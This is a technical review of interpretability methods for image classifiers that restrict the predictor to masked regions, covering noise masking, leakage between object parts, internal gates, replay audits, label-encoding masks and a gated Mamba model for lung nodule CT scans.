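Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use convolutional networks, which need something in place of the excluded pixels. Their selector is a U-Net, a network that produces an output of the same size as the image. It gives every pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1, and the predictor, a ResNet-18, receives

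masked image = M · x + (1 − M) · noise

noise = random values × SD(x) + mean(x)

The random values come from a normal distribution, and SD is the standard deviation. Matching the noise to the image's brightness and contrast makes the masked image closer to the training images than a black patch would.

The two networks train together on an equally weighted sum of five losses. The first two penalise wrong labels for the masked image and for the original, which the ResNet also classifies. The third penalises differences between the ResNet's internal summaries of these two images, and the fourth penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values.

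The fifth loss stops the selector from keeping everything. It compares the distribution of mask values with a target beta distribution (parameters 0.2 and 0.5), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. When the researchers left this loss out, the masks became almost uniformly white. The loss can fail when the images are already partly black. Ultrasound scans have large black borders, so a mask could match the target by excluding the border and keeping most of the scan.

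The table gives the percentage of correct first answers. The baseline is an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Images | Baseline | Joint training, original image | Joint training, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 32 pixels wide) | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

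Masking lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on ImageNet and 8.4 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, the masked version scored 59.97%, compared with 57.23% for the baseline, so the masks seem to reduce the influence of the background.

### Two leaks in the noise

Formby and colleagues' equations let excluded regions affect the classifier's answer in two ways, despite their claim that the masks give "a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier".

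The first is the soft mask. The researchers describe the masks as nearly binary, but in their target distribution only about 51% of the values are below 0.1 and 10% are above 0.9. The other 39% lie in between. Even a low value lets information through if the region is large. In an excluded area of 100 × 100 pixels with M = 0.05, brightening the original by one standard deviation brightens each masked pixel by 0.05 standard deviations, which the noise hides. But noise cancels out when a network averages over many pixels. Over all 10,000 pixels, the average has a random error of only 0.95/100 = 0.0095 standard deviations, so the change is more than five times the error.

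The second leak would remain even if every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, because the noise uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole image. Suppose a husky with an average brightness of 0.4 fills half the photograph. If the other half is snow with a brightness of 0.8, the mean for the whole image is 0.6. If it is dark forest with a brightness of 0.2, the mean is 0.3. The noise has the same mean as the image, so the classifier can use the noise's brightness to distinguish snow from forest even when the background is fully masked.

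The experiments don't measure how much the trained classifier uses these leaks. The third loss encourages it to use them, because it trains the network to form the same summary from the masked image as from the original, including the background. Developers could remove both leaks by rounding the mask values and using noise with the same mean and standard deviation for every image, but they would probably have to retrain the networks.

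The design also produces two predictions per image, one with the mask and one without. Formby and colleagues suggest comparing them, because a disagreement means something outside the mask affected the unmasked prediction. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the unmasked prediction may not need the permitted region, as with the classifier that accepts either a husky or snow. A hospital that reported the more accurate unmasked prediction next to the mask would again be showing a post-hoc explanation.

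### Leakage between parts of one object

Excluding the background is not enough if an explanation refers to specific parts of an object, such as "the bird has a black bill". *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features at one part of an object contain information about its other parts. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

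They divided birds and faces into parts and computed one feature vector per part. For each part, they then trained a linear layer to predict attributes such as wing colour from that vector alone. Part specificity is the difference in performance between the right part and the wrong ones:

part specificity = score from the matching part − average score from the other parts

The score is average precision, which is 1 when the predictions rank every image with the attribute above every image without it. If the wing's features scored 0.40 on wing colour and the other parts' features scored 0.38, the specificity would be 0.02.

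A low specificity doesn't prove leakage, because a bird's head may really have the same colour as its wings. To check, the researchers computed the feature vectors twice with the same outlines, once with late masking and once with early masking, which prevents pixels from other parts from contributing. For DINOv3, a vision transformer, specificity on birds was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. On faces, it was 0.036 and 0.266. Early masking gave higher values for all seven networks they tested both ways, though for one the difference on birds was small (0.033 and 0.040).

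With late masking, a classifier can detect a hat or glasses from the features at a person's mouth almost as well as from the features where the hat or glasses are.

To prevent this, one two-stage classifier similar to iFAM uses a predictor that processes each part separately. It blocks attention between parts in every layer and gives each part its own copy of the extra token that collects information. Each part's features then depend only on the pixels in that part.

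They tested it on chest X-rays by measuring how often the part that gave the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. The rate was 0.58 for the single-stage version, 0.76 for the two-stage version with straight-through training, and 0.28 with soft masks. The researchers take this as proof that soft masks let the classifier exploit leakage, but the measure counts any overlap, however small, and so favours large parts. They also report that straight-through training produced the largest parts, often covering both lungs where the other versions covered one, so some of the improvement may come from size alone.

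Isolating the parts also lowered performance, as the table shows. The birds and faces columns give average precision and the X-ray column gives AUC, all in percent.

| Version | Birds | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage, late masking | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Two stages, isolated parts only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Sum of both stages | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of shortcuts. Some of it may instead come from losing legitimate context, such as an enlarged heart, which makes congestion a more likely explanation for cloudy lungs.

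They recommend adding the scores of the two stages and say that this combines high accuracy with a guarantee about the region used. But the summed score has no such guarantee, because the first stage processes the whole image and any pixel can affect the sum. Only the 81.0% version has the guarantee, and it covers only which pixels produced each part's features, not whether the part is the right anatomical region.

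### Gates inside the network

Some classifiers that appear to restrict the evidence only adjust internal features. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that multiplies each cell of the last feature map by a number between 0 and 1 before classification. The gate is trained to give higher values inside boxes that people have drawn around the objects. This is late masking with a soft mask, so regions outside the box can affect the answer in both of the ways described above.

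Liang and colleagues set out to improve Grad-CAM maps and succeeded. On birds, a score for how well the maps matched the boxes rose from 0.584 to 0.715 for a ResNet-50. The score still reached 0.683 when they trained the gate in the same way but let the classifier ignore it, so most of the improvement didn't come from the gate's effect on the decision. For a Swin-T transformer, the score rose from 0.280 to 0.896. It fell to 0.256 when they stopped Grad-CAM's gradient from passing through the gate, because the map had been showing the gate rather than the features. Liang and colleagues say that more concentrated maps don't establish what the classifier relies on.

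### Replaying a decision

With early masking, an auditor can test the claim that a region had no effect on a particular decision. For each decision, the software has to store the original image, the mask, the masked input, any random noise, the version of the predictor and its logits. The auditor then does the following:

1. Apply the stored mask to the original image and check that the result matches the stored masked input.
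2. Run the predictor and check that it gives the stored logits.
3. Overwrite the excluded pixels of the original image with something very different, such as another patient's scan, while keeping the stored mask.
4. Apply the mask, run the predictor again, and check that all the logits are the same as before, not just the label.
5. Overwrite a permitted region instead and check that the logits change. If they don't, the software may simply be returning a saved answer.

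iFAM's predictor should pass, because it receives the same tokens whatever the excluded ones contain. With the mask held fixed, the kept tokens therefore meet the strict standard of logic-based explanations, and nobody has to try every way of filling in the other pixels, since those pixels never reach the predictor. Late masking would generally fail at step 4, and so would a gate inside the network. Noise masking would fail as well, even with the same random values, because the excluded pixels change the noise.

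A replay can also fail for less obvious reasons:

- **The mask may be coarser than the outline.** *Cloak* (2026), a paper on robot control that blocks attention in the same way, excludes a patch only if the outline covers more than half of its pixels. Its patches have 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, so up to 98 pixels inside the outline can remain visible in a patch that the mask keeps. The auditor should overwrite only whole excluded patches, and the software should show users the patches instead of the smoother outline.
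- **Preparation of the image may mix regions.** Software often rescales an X-ray so that its brightest pixel is white. If that pixel belongs to a metal token, the token changes the grey levels in the lungs before anyone applies a mask. The auditor can catch this only by overwriting the pixels in the original file.
- **The block may be incomplete.** If a programmer used −10 in place of −∞, an excluded token would keep about 0.005% of the weight of a kept token with the same score.

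Differences in the last decimal places don't necessarily mean there is a leak, because computers can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Repeating step 2 a few times shows how large these differences are.

The auditor can also rerun the selector on the overwritten image instead of reusing the stored mask. This may change even iFAM's answer, because the selector processes the whole image and may select different tokens when the background changes. The excluded region then affects the decision by changing which tokens the predictor receives, and the shape of the mask can itself reveal the label.

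## Does the permitted region show which evidence was used?

We can write the decision of a selector and a predictor as

output = g(x masked by s(x), s(x))

where x is the image, s(x) is the selector's mask and g is the predictor. The mask appears twice because the predictor receives the visible pixels and also knows where they are. With the mask held fixed, the excluded pixels have no way into the formula. But they can still change the output by changing the mask, because the selector usually processes the whole image.

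### A mask that gives the answer away

Suppose a selector looks at a whole brain scan and reveals one of four patches to a predictor. If it finds a tumour anywhere, it reveals the top left patch, and otherwise it reveals the bottom right. Both patches are black. The predictor has learned to answer "tumour" for the top left patch and "no tumour" for the bottom right, so the pair is as accurate as the selector alone. The software then shows the doctor a black corner as the region behind the diagnosis.

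With the mask fixed, an auditor can overwrite the other three patches, including the tumour, without changing any logit. This classifier would fail the replay test only at the last step, because overwriting the permitted patch wouldn't change the logits either. If the predictor also gave a little weight to the permitted patch's brightness, the classifier would pass that step too.

Even a mask that opens only two patches can carry enough information to identify one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A typical vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches, so there are 19,110 possible pairs.

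### One pixel and 96% accuracy

Training can produce such a code unintentionally. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together to get the label right while showing the predictor as few pixels as possible. They proved that if the image fully determines the label and has at least as many pixels as there are classes, the best solution shows at most one pixel. The selector identifies the class and reveals the pixel that stands for it.

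A method called L2X did almost exactly this on handwritten digits. Its selector passed one of the image's 784 pixels to the predictor, which classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A network given the whole image was right 97.8% of the time.

To find out how much the visible pixels reveal on their own, Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X:

1. Toss a coin for every pixel of every training image, and hide the pixel if it comes up tails.
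2. Train a new network to predict the labels from the remaining pixels.
3. Show this network only the pixels that the selector chose, and measure its accuracy.

The coin tosses are independent of the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from the mask's shape. The remove-and-retrain test lacks this protection because it trains its new network on the same masks it tests.

| Method | Training of the predictor | Predictor's accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy |
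|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | on random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so L2X's pixel gave the evaluator almost no information. The exact figure is less certain, because the evaluator was trained on randomly masked images that showed about half their pixels and almost never just one. Jethani and colleagues report that it performed about as well as separate networks trained for each set of visible inputs, but they acknowledge that the ideal evaluator may be hard to achieve in practice.

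Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks, as the evaluator was, and trains the selector to find a few pixels from which that predictor gets the right answer. BASE-X uses the same optimisation and penalty but trains both networks together, so the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. For some 1s and 7s, BASE-X showed few or no pixels, so a blank image had become a code for a digit.

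The same thing happened on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but the evaluator, given the same regions, was right only 54.0%. The evaluator scored 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose the condition. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. These rankings make REAL-X's masks more plausible, but the evaluator is the better test for a code.

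### When one patch decides which patch counts

A selector can hide part of the evidence even when the visible patch is informative. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both cases. A mask encodes the label if the selector's choice of region adds information about the label that the visible pixels don't contain:

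P(label | visible pixels, selector chose this region) ≠ P(label | visible pixels)

This must hold for masks that actually occur, not just for isolated exceptions. If the selector chooses the same mask for every image, the mask can't encode anything.

We can calculate the effect in a small example based on theirs. An image has two animal patches and a colour patch. The label matches the left animal 90% of the time if the colour is blue, and the right animal 90% of the time if it is red. The colours and animals are independent and equally common. The selector uses the colour to choose the animal that the label usually matches, and reveals only that animal's patch.

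Suppose we see a dog on the left. If we don't know why that patch is open, we should give the label "dog" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because half the time the label depends on the other animal. If we know that the selector chose the left patch, we can infer that the colour was blue, and the probability rises to 0.9. The dog is evidence for the label, but the mask doesn't show that the colour also mattered.

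Puli and colleagues tested a version of this with real photographs of cats and dogs. They divided each image into four patches. The colour of the top left patch determined whether the label depended on the animal in the top right patch or the one in the bottom right. The scores in the table are average log probabilities of the correct label, so higher is better, and always giving both labels a probability of 50% scores −0.69.

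| What the mask shows | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best fits the answer from the whole image | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of two patches, as a code for the answer | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

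EVAL-X gives the best score to the mask that hides nothing relevant, and Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the selector may reveal only one patch, no mask can reach that score, and EVAL-X then scores two of the encoding masks above the fixed one. Remove-and-retrain did worse, because it scored those two masks as high as the best mask.

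REAL-X failed this test too. When the researchers limited it to one patch, it revealed the animal that counted in every image and left out the colour. In earlier experiments by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X had always selected the variable that decides which others count, but it could select as many variables as it needed, with a penalty for each. Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from reading a code but doesn't stop the selector from using hidden pixels to choose which evidence to show.

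Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, is EVAL-X minus a penalty for the information that the choice of region adds about the label. With a large enough penalty, every mask that encodes scores below every mask that doesn't. In practice, other networks have to estimate that information. The researchers set the penalty at 20 times the estimate because this separated encoding from non-encoding masks when they already knew which were which. On unfamiliar data, any error in the estimate would also be multiplied by 20.

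EVAL-X can't easily catch the case in the table's fourth row, where the selector chooses the patch that best fits an answer it has already reached. For example, a selector might conclude "dog" from the whole scene and then reveal a patch of brown carpet that the predictor takes for fur. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used a similar method on text. For each movie review, it showed ten words chosen for their association with the label a classifier had predicted, without testing whether those words had affected the classifier. The EVAL-X evaluator was still right 83.7% of the time, which was above the paper's threshold, so the test did not detect encoding.

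### Closing the path through the selector

The surest remedy is to use the same mask for every image, as a fixed crop does. The formula then becomes g(x masked by s, s), and the excluded pixels can't affect the decision at all. However, a fixed crop can't adjust to the position of the lungs or a tumour in each image, so it has to be large enough for every patient.

An independent segmentation network is not trained on the diagnosis, so its training does not push it to encode the diagnosis in the mask. The mask can still reveal the diagnosis by accident. If pneumonia turns the bottom of a lung white and the network leaves that area out of the mask, a short lung outline becomes a sign of pneumonia. Developers can test for this by training a classifier on the outlines alone, filled with a uniform grey. If it predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the outlines carry information about the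 disease. Some of that information may be legitimate, since the shape of the lungs also reflects the size of the heart.

Selectors that learn from the labels need more careful interpretation. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that a selector trained only to improve classification can encode the class, and they also train iFAM's selector to find parts that are consistent across images. This makes the selector less likely to learn such a code but doesn't rule it out. Formby and colleagues call the visible pixels sufficient for the prediction, but the pixels might be sufficient only in combination with the shape of the mask.

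An auditor can check for a code by combining the mask from one image with the pixels of another. In the brain scan example, the answer would always match the mask rather than the pixels. The result is less clear for realistic masks, because a mask made for one patient's lungs may cut through another's, producing a picture unlike those the predictor was trained on.

The most direct test is to change the excluded pixels and run the selector again. If the auditor replaces the tumour in the brain scan with healthy tissue, the open patch moves from the top left to the bottom right and the diagnosis flips, which shows that the patch's position encodes the diagnosis. A change in the mask alone doesn't prove this, because the mask of a selector that looks for lungs should also change when the lungs move. As with occlusion, each replacement tests only one change.

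### Five ways past a gate

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) proved a guarantee about the mask in one classifier, tried to break it in trained networks, and then asked whether the mask explains the diagnosis. After settling on the final design, they wrote down their success criteria before each experiment, and they report the failures.

The classifier judges whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is malignant. It is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts six properties that radiologists rate, such as how spiky the nodule is, and then calculates the probability of malignancy from those six numbers alone. The scan is 64 pixels wide and gives 64 tokens, one for each patch of 8 × 8 pixels. A gate computes a score s for each token and converts it with the logistic function σ:

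gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · σ(s) − 0.1))

A token is closed when its gate is exactly 0, which happens when s is below about −2.4. On new images, 66% to 69% of tokens were closed.

The network between the tokens and the six properties is a Mamba block. Instead of comparing all tokens with each other, as a transformer does, it reads them in order and keeps a running summary called the state. A token can affect the block's output in five ways:

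- **Convolution input.** Before the state changes, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it.
- **Step size.** A number called Δ controls how much the mixed token changes the state. If Δ is 0, the state stays as it was.
- **Skip connection.** The mixed token also goes to the output directly, without passing through the state.
- **Multiplying branch.** A second set of numbers, computed from the original token, multiplies the output at its position.
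- **Residual connection.** The block adds a copy of the original token to its final output.

A gate has to close a token before the convolution, which mixes each token's value into later ones. Δ seems a natural place for the gate because researchers usually describe it as the mechanism by which Mamba selects tokens, but it acts after the convolution. Suppose the convolution averages each token with the one before it, and three tokens have the values 2, 10 and 4. If we close the second token by setting only its Δ to 0, it never updates the state, but the third token has already become (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Changing the second token from 10 to −10 would change that 7 to −3. If we instead set the second token to 0 before the convolution, the third token becomes 2 whether the second was originally 10 or −10.

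Parveen and Zia prove that masking the convolution input removes all content at closed positions from the state, whatever the value of Δ. To complete the guarantee, either the part of the network that calculates the six properties must give closed positions a weight of zero, or the gate must also set the multiplying branch to zero there.

They tested this in 15 trained networks by switching off the gates on different paths. They held the gate pattern fixed, replaced the closed patches with air or extreme noise, and recorded the largest change across all held-out images. The table shows six of the ten configurations. The first column of numbers is for the six properties and the second is for malignancy.

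| Paths that the gate blocks | Largest change, property logits | Largest change, malignancy logit |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 |
| All except the step size | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution input only | 0 | 0 |
| All except the convolution input | 5.44 | 5.02 |
| Convolution input only, closed positions not excluded at the end | 5.98 | 4.14 |
| None | 6.69 | 5.40 |

Every configuration that met the conditions gave a change of exactly 0 in all 15 networks, and the three that didn't meet them gave changes between 4.1 and 6.7. The size of those changes doesn't show how much would leak in normal use, because the noise had a standard deviation 50 times the full brightness range. The zeros matter more, because even noise that strong had no effect.

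Two blocks in a row need more gates, because the second block may reopen a position that the first one closed. In untrained two-block networks, leaving the residual connection open let content at closed positions change the output by up to 225, compared with 0.36 for the multiplying branch. Blocking both paths and the convolution input returned the change to exactly zero.

### What the guarantee costs

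The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on 764 nodules from 348 patients, using five-fold cross-validation and three random starts. The table gives the average AUC, which Parveen and Zia call AUROC.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, direct diagnosis | 0.9079 |
| Convolutional network, via the six properties | 0.8454 |
| Mamba, direct diagnosis | 0.8692 |
| Mamba, via the six properties, no gate | 0.8428 |
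| Mamba with the gate | 0.8425 |
| Mamba with the gate, trained without nodule outlines | 0.8041 |

The gated network had an advantage in the comparison where it seemed to lose no AUC. During training, it received radiologists' outlines of the nodules for half of the patients, and the other networks received none. Without outlines, the gated network lost almost 0.04 in AUC. A hospital with no outlines should expect that loss, while one that has them gets the guarantee with little loss in AUC compared with the ungated version.

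Most of the AUC gap between the gated network and the best network comes from making predictions through the six properties, which lowered the convolutional network's AUC by 0.0625 even without a gate. The gated network's ratings of those properties also agreed only weakly with the radiologists' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.51 for the convolutional network. All these figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers had used some of the nodules to choose settings. They also didn't test the networks on a second dataset.

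### When the closed patches change the gate

All the zeros depend on holding the gate pattern fixed. In an earlier network trained without outlines, Parveen and Zia also replaced the closed patches with air and then recomputed the gate. The gate reopened on all 213 images, and the property logits changed by 0.445 on average. So changing the closed patches could affect the result by making them visible.

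In the final network, a token's gate score depends only on that token. If the earlier network worked the same way, every patch of air would get the same score, so the gate would open for all of them or for none. That makes a result of 213 out of 213 less surprising. The result shows what this gate did with air, not how it would respond to another patient's lung tissue.

This design also prevents the code in the brain scan example, which a selector that processes the whole image could produce. Each gate depends only on its own patch, so a tumour in one corner can't open a patch in another. The pattern of open patches may still reveal something about the closed ones, but only that each fell below the threshold.

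### What the gate learned

A gate that is exact about what it excludes could also be a good guide to which evidence the classifier used in what it keeps. Parveen and Zia checked this with a deletion test, replacing tokens with air in order of their gate scores and measuring the change in the malignancy logit. Higher is better on their scale.

The gate scored 0.905, well above the 0.655 for a random order, but all three post-hoc methods applied to the same network did better. Gradient times input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba both scored 0.927. Hidden attention, which rewrites the block's calculation as weights between tokens, scored 0.937 and scored higher than the gate in all 15 networks.

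Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the convolutional network that predicts the six properties, scoring 0.700 compared with 0.683 for a random order. The researchers' first version scored below random because it ranked tied tokens by position and always explained the answer "malignant", but they corrected both mistakes before obtaining the final result.

They then ran a remove-and-retrain test on the 16 highest-ranked tokens. A lower AUC in this test means the removed tokens carried more information about malignancy.

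| Tokens removed | Nodule in the centre | Nodule shifted by 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Gate | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| Hidden attention | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| Central 4 × 4 block | 0.647 | 0.886 |

When the nodule was in the centre, removing the middle of every picture did more damage than removing the region the gate selected. After the researchers shifted the pictures, removing the middle was useless, but the gate still found the nodule. The gate therefore responds to the image rather than always selecting the centre. But it was no better than hidden attention in either version, and the researchers ran this experiment with only one random start.

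In the most revealing test, Parveen and Zia retrained the network with shuffled ratings and diagnoses but kept the correct nodule outlines. The AUC fell to 0.480, about the level of guessing, so the network had learned nothing about malignancy. Yet its gate maps had a rank correlation of 0.993 with those of the normal network, compared with 0.992 between the maps of two normal networks with different random starts.

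So the gate had learned from the outlines where the nodule is. That helps a reader who wants to know that the diagnosis didn't come from a metal token in the corner. The open patches can't show what made a nodule look malignant, because a network that has learned nothing about malignancy opens the same ones. The separate maps for the six properties were no better. After the researchers subtracted what the six maps had in common, the remainders from two normal networks had a correlation of only 0.078, so a map for "spiky" was not stable enough to interpret.

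The shuffled labels also make it mildly less likely that the gate's pattern is a code for the diagnosis, since a gate that comes out the same with random diagnoses can't have developed a code for the correct ones. The pattern may still reveal the nodule's size, which is part of the medical evidence.

### Ranking patches inside the permitted region

Parveen and Zia suggest combining the gate with a post-hoc method. The gate determines which patches the prediction can use, and the heatmap ranks those patches. On their network, the post-hoc methods they ran give closed tokens a score of zero, so the combined map can't highlight a patch that the fixed mask excludes.

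This solves the problem of the blind band, where Grad-CAM coloured pixels that had no influence. It also limits the damage from a bad heatmap, because the ranking can be wrong only among the 20 to 22 patches open on a typical scan. For other classifiers, the software may have to set the excluded patches to zero itself, because Grad-CAM's averaged gradient, for example, could colour an excluded position that still contains nonzero features.

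The zeros on closed patches can also make the combined map look more complete than it is. When a patch's score is well below −2.4, a small change to the score leaves the gate at 0, so the derivative is zero. A gradient map therefore shows nothing at a closed patch, even if we include the gate in the calculation. But a large change can open the patch and alter the answer, as the test with air showed. This is the saturation problem again, now in the selector, so the heatmap misses the effect that a closed patch can have through the selector, which is the one path the guarantee doesn't rule out.

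The ranking within the permitted region has the same weaknesses as any other heatmap. It can miss two patches when either alone is sufficient for the prediction. It may also highlight a patch because of information from its neighbour, since the convolution and the state mix the open tokens.

The gate does make these weaknesses easier to test. A developer can remove an open patch by closing its gate, without having to choose a colour to paint over it. With 21 open patches, removing each one and each pair takes 231 runs of the network, compared with 2,080 for all 64 patches. The 231 runs would show directly which patches, alone or in pairs, the diagnosis needed under that mask, and the developer could use the heatmap to decide which larger groups to try next.
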